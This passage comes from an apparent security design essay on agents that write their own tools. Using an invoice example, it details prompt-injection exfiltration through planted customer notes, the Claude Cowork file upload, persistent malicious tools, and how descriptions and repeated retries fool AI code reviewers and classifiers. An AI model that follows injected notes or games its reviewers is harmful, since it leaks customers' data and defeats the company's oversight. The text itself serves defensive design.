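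Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing file. The agent's equivalent would be a separate permission for each reminder, valid for one invoice and one customer, which would leave little authority for an attacker to misuse. This is harder than it was for the compiler, because the user's request and the attacker's note reach the model in the same stream of text. The component that issues the permissions has to work from the company's records, since it can't trust the agent's account of who asked for what.

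### Files sent out under the attacker's key

In the Claude Cowork attack mentioned earlier, a planted file got the agent to upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The attacker supplied a credential rather than stealing one. Anthropic doesn't name the outside party that reported the attack, but its description matches PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which appeared two days after Cowork's release. Willison (2026) summarised PromptArmor's report under the same title on January 14.

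The network proxy checked only the destination, and Anthropic's service was on its list of permitted addresses. None of the user's own credentials left the computer, so a broker that hid all of them would have made no difference.

Anthropic now considers each entry on its list of permitted addresses a grant of capabilities, because permitting an address permits every function available there. In this case, those functions included uploading files to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations.

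Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests with the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. It has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's. But hostile code runs in the same machine, and might get around the proxy if it gained full control there. Anthropic says of Cowork's isolation in general that only the protections enforced outside the machine's own kernel would survive that.

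The invoice attacker could try the same thing if he uses the same accounting service as the company. His note would include a key to his own account and ask the agent to back up the customer list there. An agent with a shell could do this in one command. The reference agent would need a tool that accepts a key as an input, and might have to request that tool first. In both cases the data would go to the accounting service's normal address, so a check on addresses alone would allow it.

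A broker can stop this by discarding any credential that comes from inside. In *Architecture*, the documentation of a small agent platform, the proxy removes authorisation headers from every request before it adds its own. The backup would then fail or end up in the company's own account. This works only for keys in headers. An attacker could still put a key in the URL of a request to a service that accepts keys there, as FRED does.

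When injected text steers an agent into sending data out, the attack is hard to find afterwards because, as Anthropic points out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

### Limits on what the credential can do

The company can narrow the credential's scope, which is the set of operations the service allows with it. With a read-only accounting key, the planted note can't get the agent to cancel the attacker's debt or change the bank details on an invoice. Anthropic objects that relying on narrow scopes assumes a model can't do much with a limited token. That assumption fails here, because the agent can still read every customer's name and debt and email the list.

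The service also limits how narrow a scope can be. Anthropic's guide to GitHub lists the same scope, `repo`, for copying a private repository and for proposing changes to it. Mail services often have a similar problem, because permission to send mail usually covers any recipient.

Authorising each action is more precise. Before the broker adds a key, ordinary code can check what the request would do. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the address, the type of operation, the customer account it affects, the volume of data and the user's rights. OpenAI lets a developer list which of a server's tools the agent may call. In NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, an agent can act only if the network rules allow the destination, the service accepts the credential, and the agent has permission for that category of action.

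For the invoice agent, the rules could allow only listing overdue invoices and sending reminders. They would block a bulk export of customer records or an upload to another company's account, but the agent could still email out the list of overdue invoices, because sending email is allowed. NVIDIA recommends letting agents draft messages freely but having a person review each one before it is sent. A careful reviewer would probably catch the list.

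Closing the remaining gap requires limits on the content of the action, most obviously on an email's recipients. The email tool would accept an invoice number instead of an address and look up the customer's address in the accounting service, so the agent could no longer send the list to a stranger.

But customers fill in the invoice notes, so the attacker may well be a customer with an address on file. The agent could send him a reminder about his own overdue invoice with the whole customer list in the text, and the recipient check would pass. To prevent this, the tool has to write the message from a fixed template and take the name, amount and due date from the accounting record, so that the agent chooses only which invoice to send a reminder for.

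Limiting how much the tool can do reduces the remaining risk. The tool could send at most one reminder per overdue invoice per day, so an attacker could not use the agent to flood customers with mail. If the agent could also grant discounts or refunds, a cap on each one and on the daily total would limit the loss, although an attacker could still take the permitted amount.

The note could also simply ask the agent to skip the attacker's invoice. The agent would then make no call for that invoice, so a check on calls would have nothing to examine. The company would notice only if it compared the reminders sent with the list of overdue invoices.

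## Writing tools in a separate process

An email tool that uses a fixed template and looks up each recipient itself protects the company only if the agent can't bypass it. An agent that writes its own tools could write a second email tool without those limits, and an attacker could plant a note instructing it to do so.

The new tool would also outlast the session. Suppose the attacker's note describes a "reconciliation step", and the agent writes a tool called `prepare_reminders` that lists the overdue invoices and uploads the customer list to the attacker's server. A week later, in a new session, the agent looks for a way to prepare reminders, finds this tool and runs it. The attacker may have deleted the note by then. The model's resistance to injected instructions no longer helps, because the new session's input contains none.

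With a separate author, as in the reference design, the attacker's demand has to get through the build request, an author that has never read the invoices, and the reviewer.

### Tendril: one agent writes, registers and runs

In Tendril, by contrast, the same model writes, registers and runs a missing tool, "all without asking", as its developer walmsles puts it. According to a June 2026 code review by the Commonplace developers, who make a knowledge base for agents, the model has three tools, which list what is in the registry, register new code and run registered code by name. The model can't pass code directly to the tool that runs it. walmsles had to enforce this in the program because models tended to run arbitrary code whenever they could.

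The rule requires the agent to save code in a file, where a person can read it, before running it. It does little to limit the agent, which can register any code and run it in the next call. The Commonplace developers found checks on names, formats and file paths, but no check on whether a new tool was correct or safe.

The remaining protection is Deno, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript with restricted permissions. A tool in Tendril can read and write only in the user's workspace folder, and it has a time limit and a cap on its output. When esafak raised the risk to a bank account, walmsles replied that the sandbox lets tools reach only the network addresses the user has allowed. But in the code that the Commonplace developers reviewed, a tool can contact any address if the user's list is empty.

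The workspace folder also contains the registry and every tool's source code. A running tool can write there, so it could probably change other tools without going through registration. Tool descriptions are also a risk, because Tendril's instructions require the model to list its tools before every action, and the list includes each tool's description and advice on when to use it. If an attacker gets a sentence into one of those fields, the model will read it again in every later session.

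The five local models that failed walmsles's test were Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.1, Devstral Small 2 and Salesforce's xLAM-2, and walmsles reported that they failed in distinct ways. The loop requires a model to check the registry, write working code, register it and run it in the right order, so a model can fail without writing bad code. The results also come from one developer's test of small models, while Tendril normally uses a larger one, Claude Sonnet.

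### From request to submission

In the reference design, the agent's build request starts a longer process. The request should have only a few fields: what the tool should do, what goes in and what comes out. The agent might ask for a tool that lists the invoices that fell due before October 1. The author first turns this into a more general specification, in which the date is an input:

```
name:     list_overdue_invoices
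purpose:  list unpaid invoices due before a given date
input:    as_of (date)
output:   invoice number, customer number, amount,
          due date, customer's note
limits:   read only; at most 500 invoices per call
errors:   refuse an invalid date; never return request headers
```

The output includes the customer's note because some customers use it to dispute a bill or report a payment, and the company doesn't want to press those customers for payment. If the company didn't need the notes, it could leave them out of the specification, and the planted text would never reach the agent through this tool.

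The author model then writes the code. In *Self-Extending AI* (2026), a developer's guide to building such a system, the model must write exactly one function, declare the type of every input and of the result, and use only Python's standard library unless told otherwise. The registry uses the declared types to work out automatically which inputs the tool accepts. The guide presents the library rule as a way to avoid missing or conflicting packages, but the rule also keeps out compromised ones.

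Next comes the manifest:

```
tool:        list_overdue_invoices
version:     1
credential:  accounting (read only)
network:     accounting.example, read requests to /invoices
files:       none
libraries:   standard library only
```

The manifest is the author's own claim about the tool, and the code may do something else. But it gives a reviewer something to compare with the code and gives a sandbox a list to enforce. A tool that lists invoices has no obvious need for a second network address or a key that can change records, and either would be easier to spot in a six-line manifest than in a long program. The manifest lists only what a tool can reach, so a reviewer can't use it to check what the tool sends there.

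dd8601fn's comment mentions no tests, but the author needs somewhere to try its code. It can run the function against a stand-in for the accounting service, a small program that returns made-up invoices: one already paid, one due today, one without a due date, and one with an instruction hidden in its note. The test sandbox needs no real key and no connection to the real service. If the finished tool will receive a key, as in dd8601fn's design, the test can supply a fake one and fail the tool if that key appears in its output. This would catch the forgotten debugging lines behind most of the careless leaks that Chen and colleagues found. A stand-in can't reveal every mismatch with the real service, though, such as FRED's requirement that the key go in the URL.

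Finally, the author submits the request, specification, code, manifest and test results for review. The description has to go with the code, because Chen and colleagues could identify 76.3% of their leak cases only by reading both together. The author does not have permission to register the tool.

*Self-Extending AI* shows why a separate author model isn't enough. The guide's design has a separate code generator and a validator that inspects the code without running it and returns errors for correction. The registry then loads the accepted code into its own process. The guide says this code runs in a restricted environment, but its sample program gives the code all of Python's built-in functions, including those that open files and load libraries. If the validator misses something, the new tool can use whatever the registry can.

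### What the author should see

The author needs enough information to write a correct tool, but very little of it has to come from the agent's session.

| Give the author | Keep from the author |
|---|---|
| The fields of the build request | The agent's conversation |
| The service's documentation, chosen by the builder | Web pages the agent found |
| The names and permissions of available credentials | The credentials |
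| Made-up invoices in the right format | Real invoices and customer records |
| The reviewer's objections | The right to register or run tools in production |

Giving the author the whole conversation would explain why the agent needs the tool, but it would also expose the author to the planted note if the conversation contains it. The author is also a language model, so the injection could work on it too. The attacker could then influence code that the company keeps and runs with its credentials, which is more useful to the attacker than influencing the agent for one session.

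A short request can also carry the attack. In the invoice example, the agent asks for its first tool before it has read any invoices, so that request is clean, but later ones might not be. An agent that has followed the note can ask in its own words for "an export of customer records for the bookkeeper", and the author can't tell where the idea came from. Fixed fields and a length limit leave less room for persuasion, but an improper request can still fit. The harness could attach the user's original task, copied directly rather than summarised by the agent, so that a reviewer can see that the user didn't ask for an export.

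Repairs are probably the easiest way for untrusted text to reach the author, since fixing a tool seems to require the data that broke it. If the invoice tool fails on a strange record, the error message may quote the customer's note. The tool service should send the author the type of error and a made-up record with the same structure.

### Tool makers before security

Researchers originally separated writing tools from using them to save money. In 2023, a call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-4 write a Python function once for each type of task and let GPT-3.5 reuse it. GPT-4 wrote the function from three solved examples and tests from three more, then packaged the function with sample calls to show GPT-3.5 how to use it.

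On a meeting-scheduling task, the accuracy of the cheaper model, GPT-3.5, rose from 18.9% without a tool to 100% with GPT-4's function. On a puzzle about putting five objects in order, it rose from 66.4% to 79.7%. The survey *LLM With Tools* (2024) discusses this work alongside CREATOR, another early system in which models write their own tools.

This split offered little protection against an attacker, and Cai and colleagues didn't design it for that. The maker read raw examples of the task, so a note planted in one of them would have reached the maker. Nobody else reviewed the function, and the maker wrote its own tests. When a test failed, the maker could correct only the way the test called the function, not the function itself. Error messages helped it correct a mistake in only two of 60 trials. An author's own passing tests are therefore weak evidence that a tool works, and it would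 be safer to take the expected results from the specification before the author writes any code.

Their results do support using a different model to write the tools. On three of the six tasks, GPT-3.5 failed in all five attempts to write a tool, while GPT-4 succeeded in three or four of five. GPT-3.5's functions failed mainly because they were too narrow and might work only on the examples it had seen. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between using a tool and writing a general one fits walmsles's experience with local models. A company could run its invoice agent on a small local model and pay for a stronger one only when it needs a new tool.

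### Flaws in tools that agents make

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an agent writes a tool and later reuses it. They built 25 cases, each targeting a known type of security flaw, and gave the agent two tasks in each. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and save a tool for it. The second was similar but riskier. For example, the new archive might contain a file whose path leads outside the folder, so a tool that didn't check the path would overwrite a system file. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

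Across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives "over 76%" for leading models in general, but in the detailed results 76% is the highest rate for any single model. The tool was unsafe in 24 to 48% of cases, depending on the model. In another 20 to 40%, the tool was safe but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check.

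Shao and colleagues chose each case to invite a particular flaw, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary tools are unsafe. With 25 cases, one case moves a model's score by four percentage points. The model used as the judge was also one of those tested, and it received the lowest unsafe rate. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may write safer code. Still, the flaws appeared without anyone trying to manipulate the agent into writing a bad tool.

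Moving the same model into a separate process probably wouldn't make its code any better. It would let someone examine the code before it runs, which could catch some unsafe tools. It wouldn't stop the agent from using sound tools unsafely, which accounted for nearly half of the unsafe cases. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for flaws and having a second model check it again whenever an agent reuses it in a new setting. They didn't test either step, and the second would add a model call each time.

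One hand-made example shows a risk of making tools general. An agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. It later used the same tool on medical records, where it missed ages and postcodes, which can help identify a patient. The tool's description was broader than its code, so a specification should name the kind of data the tool is for as well as its inputs.

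A tool-authoring component that borrows code from the internet may also bring in malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.28% of the samples. When told to check the project's safety first, it still refused only 69.0%. Giving the component a fixed set of libraries would be safer than relying on it to judge strangers' code.

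Evidence from 2026 is less direct. Chen and colleagues found secrets written into skills' files, and 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted coding. They conclude that coding models spread insecure habits at scale. The figure doesn't show that models do this more often than people, since AI may have helped write most of the other skills too. Either way, an author that never receives a real key can't write one into a tool.

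### Narrow and redundant tools

In the Hacker News thread on walmsles's project, namuol predicted that after a few dozen sessions the registry would be mostly noise. Each tool would fit the task that produced it, many would overlap, and their inputs would be inconsistent. Another participant, sifar, expected different users to ask for slightly different versions of the same tool, and asked whether the system should update the old one or add another.

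walmsles replied that bloat hadn't yet been a problem with the strongest models, and called the project an open experiment. The model always sees the same three starting tools, however many others it has registered. But the full list of descriptions enters its context whenever it checks the registry, and walmsles doubted that a flat list would work beyond a few dozen tools. The survey *LLM With Tools* had already questioned in 2024 whether models would still pick the right tool as the collection grew. Better search may help an agent find the right one, but it doesn't reduce the number of tools that somebody has to maintain.

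gavinray described a more selective system at work. Its model searches a wiki for saved programs, writes a new one if none fits, and offers to save it if the task seems common enough. afshinmeh asked how anyone decides that such a program is correct, and gavinray answered that it solves the problem the user asked about. This is a low bar for a tool that other people will reuse. Cai and colleagues had a stricter rule for when to write a tool. Their system collected unfamiliar tasks until it had enough similar examples, and only then asked the maker for a function.

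Redundant tools would be a security problem as well as a nuisance, though nobody in the thread offered measurements. If the company has nine similar invoice tools, a reviewer is less likely to notice that the tenth sends its results somewhere else. An old duplicate may also keep a flaw that the author has fixed in the others.

dd8601fn's generalisation step should reduce the number of tools, but it can go too far. A tool that sends any request to the accounting service would replace all nine, and would also let an attacker use everything the key permits. The author should generalise over values, such as dates and customers, and leave the permissions as narrow as the original task needs. The company will then have some overlapping tools, but each can do less harm.

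### When a tool changes

Tools also have to change when the services they use change. afshinmeh gave the example of a tool that finds a website's buttons by an attribute that another site doesn't use. Cai and colleagues left upgrading tools to future work. The reference design has an update request for this, which should go through the same steps as a new tool and produce a new version alongside the old one.

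If the author replaced the old code, the company couldn't restore it when the new version failed. It also couldn't tell from the log which code had run. If the company discovered a leak a month later, the file it inspected might not contain the code that caused it. Tendril has this problem because a new tool replaces any existing one with the same name, and the Commonplace developers list version increments among the features it still lacks.

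The old approval must not carry over to a new version of the tool, because the reviewer approved particular code with a particular manifest. If approval belonged to the name `list_overdue_invoices`, an attacker could wait for a harmless first version to pass review and then get the agent to request a "small fix" that adds an outside address. The tool service should refuse to run version 2 until it passes review, and can enforce this by tying each approval to the exact bytes of the code.

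A change to a tool's description needs approval too, even if the code stays the same. Agents choose tools by their descriptions, so a new line such as "use this for every customer request" could lead an agent to run the tool on data its reviewer never considered. A new version of a library also needs approval, because it can change what the tool does without changing the author's code.

A reviewer who sees only the latest change can miss a gradual attack. Version 2 of a tool might add customers' email addresses to its output, version 3 might call an outside service to convert currencies, and version 4 might add a few more fields to that request. Each change looks modest, but together they send the customer list to an outside party. Comparing version 4 with the last version a person examined in full would show the combined effect.

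A sensible answer to sifar's question is to update a tool when its purpose and permissions stay the same, and to create a separate one when it needs another credential or address. Adding the new permissions to the old tool would give them to every task that uses it.

When version 2 of a tool is approved to fix a flaw in version 1, the tool service also has to stop running version 1, including for scheduled jobs that request it by number. Copies of the flawed code are harder to deal with. Chen and colleagues found one malicious payload in 330 files across 70 projects, under 15 skill names. An author that reuses code from earlier tools could similarly spread a flaw through a company's registry, so the registry should record which tools each new one took code from.

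## Review before a tool is registered

A registered tool may run for months without anyone reading its code again, so the best time to find a flaw is before registration. In the thread that walmsles started, dd8601fn writes that the agent can act only through "vetted functions". That design's security therefore depends on who vets the functions, what they see and how many times a bad tool can be submitted for review.

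### What the reviewer receives and returns

The author submits five items, and the reviewer compares them with one another.

| Item | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Build request, with the user's original task | Whether the task calls for this tool at all |
| Specification | Whether it covers more data or more actions than the task needs |
| Code | Whether it does what the specification describes and nothing else |
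| Manifest | Whether the code uses each credential and address, and whether the specification explains why |
| Test results | Whether the tests cover errors and hostile input, and still pass when someone else runs them |

The reviewer accepts the tool, rejects it or refers it to a person. To make a rejection useful, the reviewer should name the line of code and the part of the specification that line violates. The reviewer should not correct the code itself, because then nobody would have reviewed the correction.

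An approval should include a hash of the files, a short value computed from their contents that changes if anyone alters them. This ties the approval to the exact files reviewed. Jing found this necessary because an early version of his system checked only the description of an action, and a file swapped after approval still ran.

The hash can't cover code that runs elsewhere. If a tool relies on a hosted service, the operator can change how the service behaves after approval. Anthropic advises trying such services on fake data first.

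### Checks that ordinary code can settle

Some of these questions have definite answers that a program can work out. Before a model reads the submission, a checker can:

- list the libraries the code imports and compare them with the manifest;
- find every network address written in the code and reject any that the manifest leaves out;
- reject a key with write access if the specification says "read only";
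- rerun the author's tests, including the search for a leaked fake key;
- reject code that starts other programs or generates more code while it runs.

The checker always returns the same result for the same tool, and a persuasive description doesn't change it. But it finds only what its rules describe. It will catch an undeclared address written out in full, but may miss one that the tool assembles from pieces or reads from an invoice. The checker could reject any tool whose destination it can't determine, but this would exclude some sound tools. Only a network rule applied while the tool runs can ensure that it contacts only declared addresses.

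Models and fixed rules have different weaknesses. In Jing's tests, a model could interpret a dangerous command written in an unusual way, which fixed rules could miss. But wording that sounded like permission could mislead the model, though not the rules. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports that models detected more flaws than conventional scanners but raised more false alarms and couldn't locate flaws exactly. It recommends scanners for work that requires precision.

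The remaining questions need judgement, such as whether a payment reminder requires the customer's phone number, or whether an agent reading the tool's description would use it for the wrong task. These can't be settled by checking for forbidden functions, so a model or a person reviews them, but only after the submission has passed the fixed checks.

### Separation of duties

Companies have long used separation of duties, the rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's bill doesn't also sign the payment. The rule began in accounting and now appears in the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) applies it to code. The agents that write code can't declare their own work complete, and independent critics can veto it.

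Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) objects that the rule works for people because they can't approve their own requests, whereas "Agents can, by routing through each other." Kovrr sells AI governance software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its example is sound. One agent drafts payments, another checks their format, and a third submits those that pass. Each agent's permission looks modest, but together they can pay out money, which nobody authorized them to do.

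If the planted note leads the invoice agent to request an export tool, the agent could in effect approve its own export, because the author writes what the request describes and the reviewer confirms that the code matches. Attaching the user's original task to the request lets the reviewer notice this, but the reviewer also needs the authority to decide that a tool shouldn't exist, however well it is written.

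Kovrr's remedy puts proposers and approvers in separate tiers, with no chain of delegation between them. The agent and the author could then add a submission to the reviewer's queue, but they couldn't choose the reviewer, change its instructions or write its verdict. The reviewer also shouldn't use tools from the registry for its checks, because the author may have written them.

### What makes a reviewer independent

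The easiest step is to start a new conversation for the review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested how ten models judge code and other actions. The models judged the same action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when a user presented it in a new conversation.

When a model rated one set of software patches in a new conversation, it scored a patch that passed its tests above one that failed in 99% of cases. This fell to 92% when the model rated a patch from its own previous reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In another setting, leniency made a model five times as likely to approve code that it had written after a prompt injection. Giving models more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the leniency. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the leniency seems to come from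 the conversation itself.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found little sign that models recognise their own code in a new conversation and favour it. When they showed five models single solutions and asked "is this yours?", balanced accuracy was between 49 and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Given two solutions, most models picked the longer one as their own. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own solutions, and this preference disappeared once the researchers removed comments, type declarations and distinctive names. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), which tested security plans rather than code, likewise found no preference on average for plans labelled with the evaluator's own name.

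The better reason to use a different model family is that related models may make the same mistakes. A model that doesn't know a certain library call is unsafe could use it when writing a tool and then approve it when reviewing the tool. *Agentic Separation of duties*, a commentary by ctoadvisor, warns that a company can have many agents "but one monoculture", and recommends separate owners as well as separate models. The argument is plausible, but none of these studies measured how many more flaws a reviewer from another family would catch.

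The author and reviewer also need separate write access, whichever models they use. The author must not be able to edit the reviewer's instructions, the record of verdicts or, once review begins, the submitted files. If the two share a container with write access to the same folder, a compromised author could record an approval itself.

### How well models review code

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed a vulnerability. Five models flagged more than 95% of the vulnerable files, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, flagged 68%.

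The same five models also flagged between 88 and 97% of the fixed files, so they were flagging almost everything, whether or not it had been fixed. The true false-alarm rate is lower, because about a quarter of the alarms checked by hand were real, unrelated bugs. The models also often gave the wrong reason for flagging a file. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 96% of the vulnerable files but identified the actual vulnerability in only 54% of those cases, so it found about half of the vulnerabilities.

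Reviewing a tool is easier in one respect, because the median file in the study had 707 lines and a tool for listing invoices might have 40. Newer models may also do better, but a small local reviewer, which the reference design allows, could do worse. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and described their accuracy as "disastrously low", mainly because of false alarms.

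Descriptions can also mislead a reviewer. When the prompt asserted that the code was free of a particular type of flaw, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97% to under 4%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell least, from 96% to 89%. Models from all four families in the study were affected, so choosing a reviewer from another family wouldn't remove the problem.

Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested two real review products, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on 33 changes that reintroduced old vulnerabilities into 20 software projects. When the changes had neutral descriptions, the products rejected 29. Crude claims of authority or correctness didn't help the attacker and sometimes raised suspicion. But when another model wrote a detailed case for each change and revised it after each rejection, 32 of the 33 eventually passed. After the descriptions, commit messages and comments were removed, the products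 again caught every change they had caught in the neutral test.

Anthropic uses a similar precaution in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) replaces most permission prompts. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. In Anthropic's tests, showing it these as well made it worse at catching actions the user hadn't authorised.

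A tool reviewer needs the description as well as the code, because Chen and colleagues could identify most of the leaks they found only by reading the two together. But a persuasive description could lead the reviewer to accept bad code, so a sensible compromise is to review in two passes. First, the reviewer sees the manifest and the code without comments, and records its objections. Then it gets the specification and description and checks whether the code matches them. The second pass can add objections but can't withdraw any from the first. A person would then have to overrule mistaken objections to some sound tools.

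### The effect of retries

The reference design lets the reviewer send a tool back three times, so it may review up to four versions. Suppose it passes a bad tool 10% of the time, all four versions are bad, and each verdict is independent of the others. The chance that it passes one of them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

| Chance of passing one bad version | After two versions | After four versions |
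|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 30% | 51% | 76% |

In practice, a reviewer's verdicts on the same flaw aren't independent. In the extreme case, the reviewer always misses 10% of flaws and always catches the rest. A tool with a flaw it misses passes the first time, and resubmitting a tool with any other flaw achieves nothing, so the chance of a flaw getting through stays at 10% however often the author resubmits it.

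The results from Alexopoulos and colleagues fall between these extremes. They resubmitted 29 rejected changes unaltered, ten times each, and 25 failed every time. For each change that had needed revision to pass, they also had a model write ten new descriptions without seeing the reviewer's objections. Claude Code accepted 14% of these submissions. If the verdicts had been independent, about 79% of its changes should have passed at least once in ten attempts, but only four of nine did. Nine cases is a small sample, but it suggests some flaws are much easier to get past the reviewer than others.

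Feedback can raise the chance well above the simple calculation. Once the attacker's model could read the objections, 17 of 18 previously rejected changes passed within ten revisions. The attacker improved the case for the change but left the vulnerability in place. An author under an attacker's influence could do the same. Even an honest author tends to fix only the flaws the reviewer mentions, so the version that passes may still contain the ones this reviewer can't detect.

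The author still needs some feedback to fix a mistake in an otherwise sound tool. The reviewer can send only the mistake's category and line number, and accept only revised code in return. The tool service should count attempts against the user's original task, so that the agent can't reset the count by rewording its request.

Lowering the limit from four versions to two also helps. In the 10% example, it reduces the chance that an unsound tool passes from 34% to 19%, but more of the sound tools will reach the limit before they pass.

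A fresh reviewer can help more. It sees only the version the first reviewer accepted, not the earlier discussion, and its rejection ends the process. If it also misses 10% of bad tools, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the overall chance of accepting a bad tool falls from 34% to 3.4%. If it misses every flaw the first reviewer misses, the chance stays at 34%. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* compares layers of review to slices of Swiss cheese, which stop a hazard only if the holes don't line up. The fresh reviewer is therefore the best place to use a different model family.

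After the final rejection, the safest rule is to leave the tool unregistered and refer it to a person. That person should see every version and every objection, because repeated failures are a warning sign. Auto mode similarly hands the decision to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is present.

### Approval by people

People review poorly when they are prompted too often. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes users made.

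In an experiment reported in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own files. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default.

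The often-quoted figure that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from a smaller Anthropic test with only 52 real examples. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Auto mode missed 17% of the examples, or about nine. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%.

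In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A tool reviewer could similarly treat "email the customers" as permission to export the customer list. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of overreaching actions. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

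These figures are for individual commands, which people may see dozens of times a day. A company registers new tools far less often, which probably suits human reviewers better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may simply need correcting more often, but the gap is also consistent with people paying more attention to fewer, larger decisions.

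The company could have a person approve each new tool that sends messages, changes records or needs a new credential, and leave simple read-only tools to the automatic review. The person may not be able to read code, so the approval request should describe the manifest in plain language: "This tool can read every invoice but can't change them. It connects only to the accounting service." A sample of the tool's output would also help.

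### The invoice tool under review

Suppose the first version of `list_overdue_invoices` returns the whole failed request when the accounting service reports a fault, to help with diagnosis. In dd8601fn's design, the tool holds the accounting key while it runs, so the returned request gives the agent the key.

The manifest is accurate, and the author's tests pass because the stand-in service never reported a fault. But the specification includes the rule "never return request headers", and a reviewer that compares the error-handling code with that rule should reject the tool. The author fixes the code and adds a test in which the stand-in service fails. From then on, an ordinary program can check for this leak in every new version.

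The corrected tool rightly passes review because it uses a read-only key, contacts one declared address and returns the correct invoices with their notes. The attacker wrote one of those notes, and the tool returns it as its specification requires. If the agent follows the note and puts the customer list in an email, the invoice tool has still worked as the reviewer approved.

Anthropic makes the same point about connectors: "An audited connector isn't the same as audited data." The reviewer was given made-up invoices and code that handled them correctly. The review couldn't cover what a customer would write in a note next month, or what the agent would do after reading it. The policy gate would have to stop the email when the agent requests to send it.

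## The embedding and tool-search service

The agent in the reference design searches for tools by describing what it needs, whereas Tendril's model reads a full list. The search uses vectors from the embedding service to return the registered tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning. The agent can choose only from these results, so it cannot use an approved tool that the search misses.

### Search by meaning

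An embedding model is a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which a person can interpret on its own, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the agent searches for "customers who haven't paid" and the model turns the phrase into (2, 1, 2).

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. The search vector has length √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3, and each tool vector below has length 7.

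| Tool description | Vector | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| List unpaid invoices due before a given date | (6, 2, 3) | 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 | 20 / 21 = 0.95 |
| Email a payment reminder for an invoice | (3, 6, 2) | 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 | 16 / 21 = 0.76 |
| Convert an amount between currencies | (2, −6, 3) | 4 − 6 + 6 = 4 | 4 / 21 = 0.19 |

The invoice tool ranks first. A search for exact words would have missed it, because its description shares no words with the search phrase. Finding the vectors closest to a given one is called nearest-neighbour search. The tool service usually returns a fixed number of results, often five, and the agent reads their descriptions and picks one.

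### What the service does and needs

The embedding service embeds each approved tool description once, and the tool service stores the vector in an index, so a rejected tool never appears in a search. The embedding service also embeds each search phrase.

Neither job requires a credential, because the service never contacts the accounting service or any other account. If the model file is on a local disk, the embedding service needs no outbound connection either. The model can also be small. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) used one with 22 million parameters, while language models often have billions. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* places a local language model outside the agent's sandbox, in a process the agent can call but can't inspect or change. The same arrangement would suit an embedding model.

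dd8601fn also allows a remote model. The service would then need the provider's key and an outbound connection, and the provider would receive every search phrase.

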